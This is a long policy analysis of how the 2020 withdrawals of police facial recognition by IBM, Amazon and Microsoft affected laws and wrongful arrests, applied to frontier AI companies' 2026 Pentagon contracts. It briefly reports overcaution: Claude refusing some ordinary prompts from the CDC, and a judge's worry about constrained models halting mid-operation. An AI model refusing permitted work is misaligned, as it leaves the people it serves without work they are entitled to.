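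Police may have solved thousands of crimes with the software and also jailed innocent people for months because nobody checked where they had been. Checking an alibi takes little effort, and a department that did so would keep most of the software's benefit.

### What police would have to report

A law could require police to report every search: the date, the software and its version, the gallery, the score and rank of the person chosen, any other evidence, and whether the case ended in a conviction, an acquittal or dropped charges. Police would also need to tell defendants about the search, since defendants have the strongest reason to find an error. An independent reviewer could then reinvestigate a random sample of arrests, including those that ended in guilty pleas, to estimate how many mistakes go undetected.

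With those reports, a researcher could compare agencies that changed supplier after June 2020 with agencies that did not. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest and a worse product doubled that rate, the researcher would need about 235,000 searches with each product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Florida's shared system takes about two and a half years to run 235,000 searches.

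Even perfect records could not show the direct effect of Amazon's decision, because wrongful arrests are too rare and too few police customers lost a supplier. Washington County, the only agency known to have lost its software, ran about 1,000 searches in 2018. At that pace, it would need more than two centuries to produce enough data. Mandatory reports could still show which products and departments most often lead to innocent people being jailed.

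## Whether the withdrawals led to new laws and rules

So few police agencies lost a supplier in June 2020 that the withdrawals could have greatly affected safeguards only by changing the law. Congress has passed no law on police use of facial recognition since then. About 15 states now limit it, but five had limits by 2019. The people behind the later laws who explained their reasons seldom mentioned the companies.

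### Bills in Congress

Amazon had given Congress a year to regulate, and Microsoft had promised to stay out of the police market until there was a national law. About two weeks after these announcements, four House Democrats and two senators proposed the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have barred federal agencies from using the technology until Congress voted to allow it, and tied some federal grants to states and cities adopting moratoriums. The bill would also have stopped courts from admitting evidence that agencies gathered in breach of the ban, and let people sue.

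The bill has never become law. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation*, 2021) and again in 2023 and September 2026. In February 2026, some of them also proposed a narrower ban covering only ICE and CBP, which would have required those agencies to delete the data they had collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

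Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed regulating police facial recognition searches instead of banning them. EPIC's *Representative Lieu Introduces Bill to Limit Law Enforcement Face Surveillance* (2022) describes the first version of his bill. In July 2025 he introduced the *Facial Recognition Act of 2025*. Jimmy Gomez, who had pressed Amazon about its police customers, cosponsored it.

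Lieu's bill would require a prosecutor to get a court order before police searched a gallery of identified people. The prosecutor would have to show probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest, that the unknown person had committed a serious violent felony such as murder or robbery, and would also have to show that other ways of identifying the person had failed or were unlikely to work. In an emergency, police could search first, and the prosecutor would have 12 hours to apply for the order. These rules would have barred the search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams, because they were investigating the theft of five watches.

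Police could use only systems that went through NIST's test every year and an independent trial of the whole system, including the officers who review the results. NIST would have to test the algorithms police use, on probe images as poor as the ones they submit. Neither kind of evidence exists in the United States today. Amazon would have to submit Rekognition to NIST before police could use it again, which Gomez had asked about in 2020.

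The bill would also require agencies to remove from their galleries, every six months, arrest photographs of minors and of people who were never charged or were acquitted, so Robert Dillon's pictures would be removed. It would bar officers from searching any database containing photographs obtained in breach of a website's service agreement or privacy policy, which would probably rule out Clearview.

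The bill's enforcement is weaker. A state that ignored the rules would lose 15% of one federal policing grant. People could sue for $50,000 per violation, but an officer who relied in good faith on a court order would have a complete defence. An innocent person whom police found through a lawful search would get nothing under the bill.

LegiScan's *US HB4695* (2025) shows no action on Lieu's bill after its referral to committee on the day he introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

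The companies' conditions gave Congress little reason to hurry. Nearly every police department already had another supplier, so chiefs had little need to lobby for a law that would bring Rekognition back. Amazon also dropped its only deadline in May 2021 by making its pause indefinite.

### State and local laws before and after June 2020

States and cities have done far more than Congress. The table draws on *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025) by Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. It also includes the main city bans and later changes.

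| Date | Place | Main rule for police |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Oregon | No facial recognition with body cameras |
| May 2019 | San Francisco | No use by city agencies |
| January 2020 | California | No use with body cameras for three years |
| March 2020 | Washington State | Warrants for tracking people, notice to defendants, no arrest on a match alone |
| June 2020 | (IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdraw) | |
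| June 2020 | Boston | No use by city agencies |
| September 2020 | Portland, Oregon | No use by city agencies, with limits on businesses too |
| 2021 | Maine | Probable cause, and only for serious crimes |
| 2021 | Virginia | No use by local police without the legislature's permission; loosened in 2022 |
| 2022 | Colorado | Testing, notice to defendants, no arrest on a match alone |
| 2023 | Montana | Warrants, serious crimes only, notice to defendants |
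| 2024 | Maryland | Listed serious crimes only, notice to defendants |
| 2024 | Utah | Warrants, added to an earlier limit to serious crimes |
| 2025 | Indiana | No lineup without evidence beyond the match |

Laperruque counts one state with a limit on police facial recognition in 2017, five by 2019, a dozen in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. The pace barely changed, with a net gain of two states a year before the withdrawals, slightly more than two a year over the next three years, and one and a half a year after that. *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the Security Industry Association, the trade body for security firms, counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions. The state counts probably differ partly because Laperruque includes New Jersey, where the limit comes from a court ruling.

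State laws became stronger. The five states with limits in 2019 restricted only the use of facial recognition with body cameras. By 2022 ten states had gone further, with rules on crimes, warrants, notice or arrests. Washington had done so in March 2020, three months before the withdrawals, but most of the change came afterwards.

Some places later loosened their restrictions. After a year, Virginia replaced its near-ban with rules that allow broad police use, and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* calls those rules mostly subjective. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. California let its body camera ban expire in January 2023, and Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades* notes that no statewide rule on body cameras has replaced it. California legislators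 have considered a bill that, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, would stop police and judges from treating a match as the sole basis for an arrest, search or warrant.

The ACLU of Maryland counts more than twenty jurisdictions that have banned police use of facial recognition, including San Francisco and Vermont. But the 15 states on Laperruque's list have only about a quarter of the US population, and they do not include Florida, Texas, New York or California.

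### What the strongest rules require

Washington State's law, which Microsoft had supported, shows the clearest influence of any of the three companies. Like the law Microsoft's Brad Smith proposed in 2018, it requires companies that sell to the state's agencies to let outsiders test their software. Smith expected such a rule to open the whole market to testers, but outsiders still learn about NEC's and Idemia's software mostly from NIST.

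Washington's warrant rule is narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington and Colorado require a warrant or court order for uses such as continuous surveillance, real-time identification and tracking. Searching for a match to a still from a shop camera is not one of these uses. Both states also require training, testing, data security and a published accountability report, and police must tell defendants about a search.

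Microsoft got this law by lobbying for it, not by refusing to sell.

Virginia is the state with a numerical minimum for accuracy. Its 2022 law requires software that NIST has tested, with at least 98% true positives on a relevant set of photographs and "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. Amazon could not have sold Rekognition under that rule without submitting it to NIST for testing. The 98% minimum is easy to meet on mugshots, but even the algorithm that did best on immigration kiosk pictures missed 4.4% of people and would have failed.

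The 98% true positive rate also does not measure how often the software gives police the wrong person, which is the error that matters to an innocent suspect. The clause on demographic groups might help, but the law gives no number for "minimal".

Four states (Maine, Massachusetts, Montana and Utah) require a warrant, court order or probable cause for ordinary facial recognition searches. Spivack and Garvie (2023) argue that tracking people's movements by face without a warrant may violate the Fourth Amendment, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that people have some privacy in their movements over time. Jones (2026), in a law review note, prefers warrants to a ban because a ban would give up considerable benefits.

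Laperruque thinks requiring warrants would hinder police little, because a picture of someone committing a crime is itself probable cause to search for that person, while a picture of a peaceful protester is not. By the same reasoning, a judge could have approved the search that found Williams, since the Detroit still showed a man stealing watches. Warrants protect people from searches police had no good reason to run, but do little for a lookalike who turns up in a justified search.

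The state laws also have exceptions. Montana allows searches for witnesses to a serious crime, and Laperruque worries that one assault at a protest could become a pretext for identifying everyone nearby. Arizmendi explains in *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance* that Montana also exempts searches for missing people and unidentified bodies. Utah exempts airports, public schools and courthouses, as well as any case with documented suspicion that a specific person threatens a violent felony. Laperruque reads that last exemption as allowing police to scan crowds in some cases.

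Seven states bar police from making an arrest based solely on a match. Police can easily satisfy this rule and still make a wrongful arrest. In more than half of the ACLU's cases, they had followed the match with a lineup, so the arrest did not rest on the match alone.

Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) deals with that problem directly. If police used the software to identify a suspect, they may not hold a lineup unless other evidence supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime. Under that rule, an officer in Dillon's position would have needed something like a phone record or a number plate sighting before showing the restaurant manager any photographs.

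The sentence leaves unclear how much other evidence is enough, and whether an officer's opinion that the two faces look alike would count. It restricts lineups but not arrests, so an officer could skip the lineup and apply for a warrant. As Indiana Courts (2025) described the bill in committee, a court could suppress an identification if police broke the lineup rules, which at least gives prosecutors a reason to care whether police follow them.

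None of the 17 known wrongful arrests came from a police investigation in a state on Laperruque's list while its limit was in force. New Jersey and Maryland police were responsible for three, but before their states had rules. If the laws made no difference, one would expect perhaps two or three of the arrests since June 2020 to have come from states with limits. Five of the states with limits make police or prosecutors tell defendants about face searches, so mistakes there should be easier to find. This suggests that the laws help, but the evidence is modest because the cases cluster in Detroit and Jacksonville, and the states that passed laws may have had more careful police to begin with.

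### Rules won in court

Robert Williams sued Detroit with the ACLU and got more in the 2024 settlement than any legislature has given people in his position. The settlement requires police to have evidence that corroborates a facial recognition match before they put the person in a photo lineup. They must use a different photograph from the one the software returned, and they may not tell the witness about the match. They must also train officers in the technology's risks and tell defendants when they used it.

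The rule about the photograph is sensible because the software chose the picture for its resemblance to the still, so a witness who sees the same picture is repeating the software's comparison. Another photograph of the same person shows whether they still resemble the person in the still. According to the news site Royal Examiner, the ACLU's Nathan Wessler added that police can no longer apply for an arrest warrant based solely on facial recognition results. The settlement binds only one city.

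In *New Jersey v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that defendants have a right to know that police used facial recognition. Laperruque writes that the defence might find out the algorithm and its settings, the quality of the probe image, any edits to it, and the other faces on the candidate list.

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against the detective who had him arrested. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. In his letter announcing IBM's withdrawal, Arvind Krishna had asked Congress to change the qualified immunity doctrine, but Osorio overcame that defense at this stage under existing law.

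Meredith found good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he came to suspect Osorio. According to ID Tech, the detective denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

The ruling may help other plaintiffs, but a district judge's decision does not bind other courts, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The ruling also concerns a match that no other evidence supported. Police who added a lineup could say it corroborated the match, and a court would have to decide whether a witness picking a lookalike counts as corroboration. Dillon's case could raise that question.

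The withdrawals contributed little to these court rules. Plaintiffs could sue because police had kept using the technology and made mistakes with it.

### Whether lawmakers acted because the companies left

The best evidence for the withdrawals' influence is the first moratorium bill. Its sponsors said it followed "recent pledges by leading technology companies" to pause sales (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation*, 2020). They also cited NIST's findings on bias and Williams's arrest, which had made the news that week.

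The announcement quotes 13 politicians and campaigners. Twelve mentioned racism or racial bias, and three referred to the Detroit case. Only one, Lauren Sarkesian of New America, mentioned that the companies had stopped selling. Pramila Jayapal said she had for years been calling on companies like Amazon to stop. ETCentric's *Big Tech Companies Pull Back on Facial Recognition Products* quotes Senator Edward Markey, another sponsor, calling Amazon's pause a positive step but asking it to leave the business altogether. These people wanted a ban before June 2020, and the withdrawals gave them a new argument for it.

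The argument did not last long. In 2023 the sponsors pointed to reports that hundreds of local, state and federal bodies had used the technology (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023). In September 2026 they talked about the phone app that immigration agents use, protesters and wrongful arrests. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports their reasons at length, and the 2020 withdrawals are not among them.

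State lawmakers had similar concerns. *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (The Star, 2021) attributes the limits in at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities to fears about civil rights, racial bias and privacy. Indiana's law came from a campaign about eyewitness identification. *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* (Sanford, 2025) credits the Innocence Project and a Notre Dame law clinic, which brought in Leon Benson, whom a jury wrongly convicted of a 1998 murder after a witness misidentified him from about 150 feet away in near darkness. His case did not involve facial recognition. The bill's sponsor, Senator Liz Brown, spoke of protecting the innocent from wrongful convictions, according to Indiana Senate Republicans.

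Local campaigns for bans were also well under way before the companies withdrew. Boston voted for its ban two weeks after Amazon's announcement, but neighbouring Somerville and Cambridge had already passed theirs. In 2021 King County, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, banned its own agencies from using the technology, which went further than the state law Microsoft had supported.

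The withdrawals may still have influenced lawmakers who didn't mention them. For example, a legislator who read in June 2020 that Amazon had stopped selling facial recognition to police may have found it easier to vote for a ban. Hearing transcripts and lawmakers' emails from the states that acted between 2020 and 2022 could show whether this happened. The protests, the Williams case and the withdrawals all fell within a few weeks, so it is not possible to tell how much each contributed to a general shift in opinion.

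The companies might also have influenced the law by lobbying. ETCentric reports that Amazon and other large firms wanted a federal law to avoid a patchwork of state ones, and that critics expected them to push for a weak one. Microsoft is on record as supporting state bills before the withdrawals, but it is harder to establish what any of the three companies did about police use afterwards. Federal disclosure forms list the bills that a company's lobbyists worked on but not the side they took.

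Leaving the market may have weakened the companies' interest in a national law. A company selling face searches in fifty states has a commercial reason to want one rule instead of many different state rules. After it stops selling, only its rivals have to deal with those differences.

### What each answer can claim

People who think the withdrawals lowered safeguards can point out that six years later, Congress has still not set a national minimum. Smith had warned that without a law the market would reward the least careful seller, and police in most states can buy from any vendor and search any gallery. But Congress also had not passed a law while the companies were selling to police, and a company with so few police customers probably could have done little to make Congress act by staying in the market.

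The ACLU and its allies expected lawmakers to follow the companies' example. One federal bill mentioned the withdrawals, but it did not pass. State laws became much stronger during this period, and the withdrawals may have contributed, though how much is unknown. Even a small contribution could outweigh the withdrawals' tiny direct effect.

The view that the withdrawals changed little fits the dates of the laws best. States added limits at about the same pace before and after the withdrawals, and the reasons lawmakers gave would have existed without them. The view fits the content of the laws less well, since that changed a good deal after 2020, but the protests and Williams's arrest are enough to explain the change.

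Campaigners who want bans rather than safeguards have a mixed record. They won bans in about twenty places, but Virginia and New Orleans later retreated from theirs. Most of the newer state laws tell police how to use facial recognition, which these campaigners had feared would make it permanent. Dillon's lawyers listed places with bans, which Waagmeester (2026) describes as politically "deep blue" in *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*. Republican-governed Montana, Utah and Indiana chose rules instead, and those rules now protect people whom a campaign for a ban would probably not have reached.

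## What the case means for frontier AI companies

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had so little police business in 2020 that their exit is a poor guide to the effect of an important supplier leaving. Companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now face the same choice with more at stake. Police, intelligence agencies and armed forces want to use these models to search records, analyse intelligence and plan operations. A company can refuse them, sell to them with limits on use, or accept any use the law allows.

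### Google and Project Maven

Google tried refusing first. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology under a contract that its managers valued at about $9 million. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and some resigned. In June 2018 the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

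Palantir, a data analysis company with long experience of intelligence work, took over from Google. In 2024 the Army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help commanders find targets. Google's exit did not end the programme, and no one has shown that it slowed the work. Outsiders cannot judge whether it made the work less careful, because neither company's safeguards on it are public.

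The indirect effect was an internal rule at Google, a pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google removed it in February 2025, after a little over six and a half years. Axon refused to put face matching on police cameras for about as long.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic sold to the government and set limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

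The limits caused friction over domestic surveillance before the Pentagon objected to them. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors who wanted to use its model, Claude, in work for federal law enforcement agencies, because its policy barred surveillance of Americans. White House officials were reportedly annoyed.

Anthropic's later dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy was looser for military users than for the public, and let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But it always barred mass surveillance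 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the words "any lawful use" go into every contract for AI services.

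On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for firms through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was a necessity.

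Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had declined his offer of joint research to improve them. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Clearview had done something similar with individually harmless photographs. Amodei promised to help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another supplier.

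The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed up to six months where they were hard to replace. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place.

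The limits on the military's use of Claude were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or the risk scores that a monitor on the military version of Claude gave them. If an analyst had used Claude to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower.

The Pentagon said it distrusted Anthropic partly because one of the company's executives had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a company spokesperson denied discussing specific operations with the department, and Amodei had told officials that he did not object to that use. A supplier that cannot see how customers use its product has to ask them, but the Pentagon treated asking as hostile.

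### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing it. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, an official had emailed the company about a contract, saying "we are very close here". By April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

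The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a model once the military had it.

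The worry still has some basis, because a model can decline a request without anyone switching it off. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem. An army can test for refusals before it relies on a model, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it.

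On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

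### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract still allows "all lawful purposes". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* describes this as perplexing, since the first two limits looked like the ones that had caused Anthropic's deal to fail.

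One clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* notes that Congress has set no limits of its own, so the department could change its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. This is clearest for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date.

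The surveillance language in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was weak at first. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI published an addition that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Amodei had described this gap four days earlier. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement. The word "deliberate" still leaves room for surveillance that accidentally includes Americans.

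OpenAI mainly argues that it can enforce its limits. Its models run only in the cloud, where it runs and can update its own filters, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. It criticizes rivals for relying mainly on usage policies, and the court record suggests this was fair to Anthropic. OpenAI's written limits may therefore be weaker than Anthropic's but more effective in practice.

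Outsiders cannot check whether the contract does what OpenAI says, and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof. The outlet had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which covers the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks. Hegseth's January order implies that Google's contract also contains the words "any lawful use". In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls that senior managers insisted the company would not give in. He writes that it then signed quietly, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, maintained that Google's principles "haven't changed".

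Google employees protested again, as they had in 2018, but this time the company has not withdrawn. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes the resignation of research engineer Sofia Liguori. The BBC found several others who had left or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

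### Five questions for a company

The model of a withdrawal's effects combines market share, the quality of the replacement and any new rules. Based on this model, a company could answer five questions before deciding whether to withdraw.

| Question | Police face searches in 2020 | The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the company's share? | One known police customer among three companies | First on classified networks, with an agreement worth up to $200 million |
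| How good are the substitutes? | NEC led the NIST test; Clearview was worse for privacy | OpenAI signed the same day; eight companies had agreements by May |
| Can it see and stop misuse? | Amazon hosted the searches but required no threshold | Anthropic could not see prompts; OpenAI says it can enforce its limits |
| Will the buyer accept conditions? | Deputies ignored Amazon's advice | The Pentagon accepted two limits for about two years, then refused |
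| Would leaving change the rules for everyone? | One federal bill cited the withdrawals, and it failed | OpenAI tightened its contract; Congress has set no limits |

The effect of a company's exit on a particular use depends on its share of that use. If a company supplied most of the AI an army uses for translation but none of the AI it uses for targeting, its exit would not affect targeting.

A frontier company may have more leverage over the government on the hardest tasks than Amazon had over police, because substitutes can be good enough for one job and not for another. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the government gave itself six months to replace it. Agencies then took an interest in Mythos.

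A frontier AI company has much less leverage over tasks that an open-weight model can do. Developers of these models publish the trained weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot see how people use it or take it back. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. Sorting through purchased location records probably requires a model that is cheap to run at large scale more than a highly capable one, so a company that withdraws over surveillance may withhold very little. Its refusal would matter more for autonomous weapons, which need to be reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

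Companies can do the most about the third question. A company can design its service so that it sees at least some record of use, as OpenAI says it has done, or agree with the buyer on an independent inspector with a security clearance. If the buyer refuses all forms of checking, the company should assume that the buyer will respect its limits only while they are convenient.

### A worked example

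All the numbers here are invented. A company supplies 30% of the AI models an army uses. Each supplier gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well its safeguards protect the public, and the replacement supplier would score 50. The company's own score depends on the terms on which it could stay. Leaving instead of staying with limits it can monitor, for example, has a direct effect of

0.3 × (50 − 70) = −6

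| Terms on which the company could stay | Its score | Direct effect of leaving | Total effect, with a chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits it can monitor | 70 | −6 | −4 |
| Limits it cannot monitor | 55 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Any lawful use | 45 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

The last column assumes that leaving raises the chance of a new law by 10 percentage points, and that the law would add 20 points to every supplier's score. Leaving therefore adds an average of 2 points (0.1 × 20). The company would have to raise the chance of a law by 30 percentage points to justify giving up limits it can monitor, or by 7.5 percentage points if it cannot monitor them.

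A company can easily make the mistake of comparing leaving with terms the buyer has not offered. Anthropic wanted to keep its existing limits, though it could not monitor compliance with them. By late February the Pentagon was offering only the terms in the table's bottom row, so the choice was between refusing and accepting any lawful use. In this example refusing is better because the replacement has some limits. If the replacement scored 40, refusing would be directly worse by 1.5 points, and the case for it would depend on the chance of a law.

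Retaliation also changes the result. Suppose the government punishes the company, and the other suppliers, which hold 70% of the market, loosen their limits out of fear and lose 3 points each. That takes another 2.1 points off every total. The middle row falls to −1.6, so leaving no longer produces a net gain, while the bottom row stays positive at +1.4.

### Where the comparison with facial recognition fails

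Police could choose from dozens of suppliers, so the withdrawals of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft barely affected them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If three leading AI companies refused the same use, a buyer would have to accept a weaker model or change its terms. Competition law might prevent an explicit agreement, but OpenAI says several frontier laboratories generally share its three limits, so companies could adopt the same position separately. Anthropic's refusal would have had much more force if OpenAI had insisted on the same wording.

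A company that hosts a general model can also watch for misuse, since every request passes through its computers. A supplier of face search software installed on a police server cannot see searches this way. But hosting does not guarantee monitoring, and Amazon never showed that it monitored Washington County's searches. On classified networks, the model's maker may lose the ability to see requests altogether, as Anthropic did.

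A face search product does one thing, so Amazon could not keep the harmless part of its police business and refuse the rest. A general model can both draft memos and analyse intelligence, so a company can forbid particular uses and keep the customer. But the variety of uses also makes limits easier to get around, since an officer barred from asking for mass surveillance could ask for a hundred separate summaries instead.

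Police departments had no way to punish Amazon for leaving, apart from complaining to newspapers. The federal government buys from almost every large company's customers, and it tried to turn Anthropic's customers against it. Unlike Amazon, Anthropic wanted to keep selling on its existing terms, and it had offered to help with a handover if the Pentagon refused. Refusing quietly may not be safe either. Lin attributed the punishment to Anthropic's public criticism, but the Washington court found no unlawful retaliation.

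### Why organisations drop algorithms

People outside AI companies can also end harmful uses of a system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon algorithms in fields such as welfare, hiring and policing. Organisations had dropped 24 of the systems in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so 24 out of 40 is not the success rate of campaigns in general.

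The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order. People discovered a system or the harm it did, gathered evidence, and publicised it. The owner then responded, decided whether to repair or abandon the system, and dealt with what was left behind. Most abandoned systems ended because an organisation that built or used them chose to stop. Few owners publicly explained why, and those who did often cited the harm. Shareholder pressure or cost may also have mattered, but public documents seldom show it.

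Organisations gave up consumer products faster than systems that agencies use on people who may not know about them. A stand-alone chatbot was easier to drop than software that other procedures depended on. Press attention and outside audits also led organisations to act sooner, and many cited one such audit, *Gender Shades*, when they paused facial recognition. New laws that banned a specific use worked much faster than lawsuits under existing laws. In Idaho, for example, lawyers spent 2,000 hours on a case for people whose home care an algorithm had cut.

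Military and police uses of frontier models do poorly on nearly all of these points. The people affected do not know they are affected, outsiders cannot test a classified system, and contractors build the models into their own products. Employees and suppliers are among the few people who could discover a problem and tell others, so it is more important that suppliers can see how customers use their models and that employees can speak up.

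When a police department drops a product, the company often keeps selling it to others, just as police find other sellers when a company withdraws. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, and a month later the company renamed itself Geolitica. It still had contracts with dozens of other cities. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, bought Geolitica's intellectual property.

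### The arguments for leaving and for staying

The best practical reason to leave, apart from any refusal on principle, is that a company should not go on making promises it cannot keep. Anthropic told the public that its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, but it had no way to find out whether they were. While it stayed, its reputation for caution could reassure people about uses it knew nothing about. By refusing publicly, a company also shows legislators and rivals exactly which term the buyer insists on. OpenAI's amendment on purchased data followed Amodei's statement within days. OpenAI was under pressure from other critics too, but this is still better evidence of an indirect effect than anything that followed the 2020 withdrawals.

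The counterargument is that the Pentagon could replace everything it lost. It had OpenAI as a supplier the same day and eight companies two months later. The other suppliers also saw the consequences of refusing, and trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A gain in one rival's contract may not last if every future supplier is more afraid to object.

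The argument for staying is that only a supplier can build safeguards into the service. Law and policy are slow, and outsiders are shut out of classified work, but a company that runs the model can filter requests and keep trained staff nearby. If it leaves, the buyer may choose a supplier that does neither, or an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Amodei preferred to stay, and wrote that, as far as he knew, the two limits had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

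But staying protects people only if the company uses its position, which Amazon did not do in Washington County. Pressure to loosen the limits also grows with the size of the contract, and the public cannot see when a company gives in. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but since February 2026 it has known how the government might retaliate.

Some people think a company should accept any lawful use because elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight wars. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer says a company may decline the government's business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

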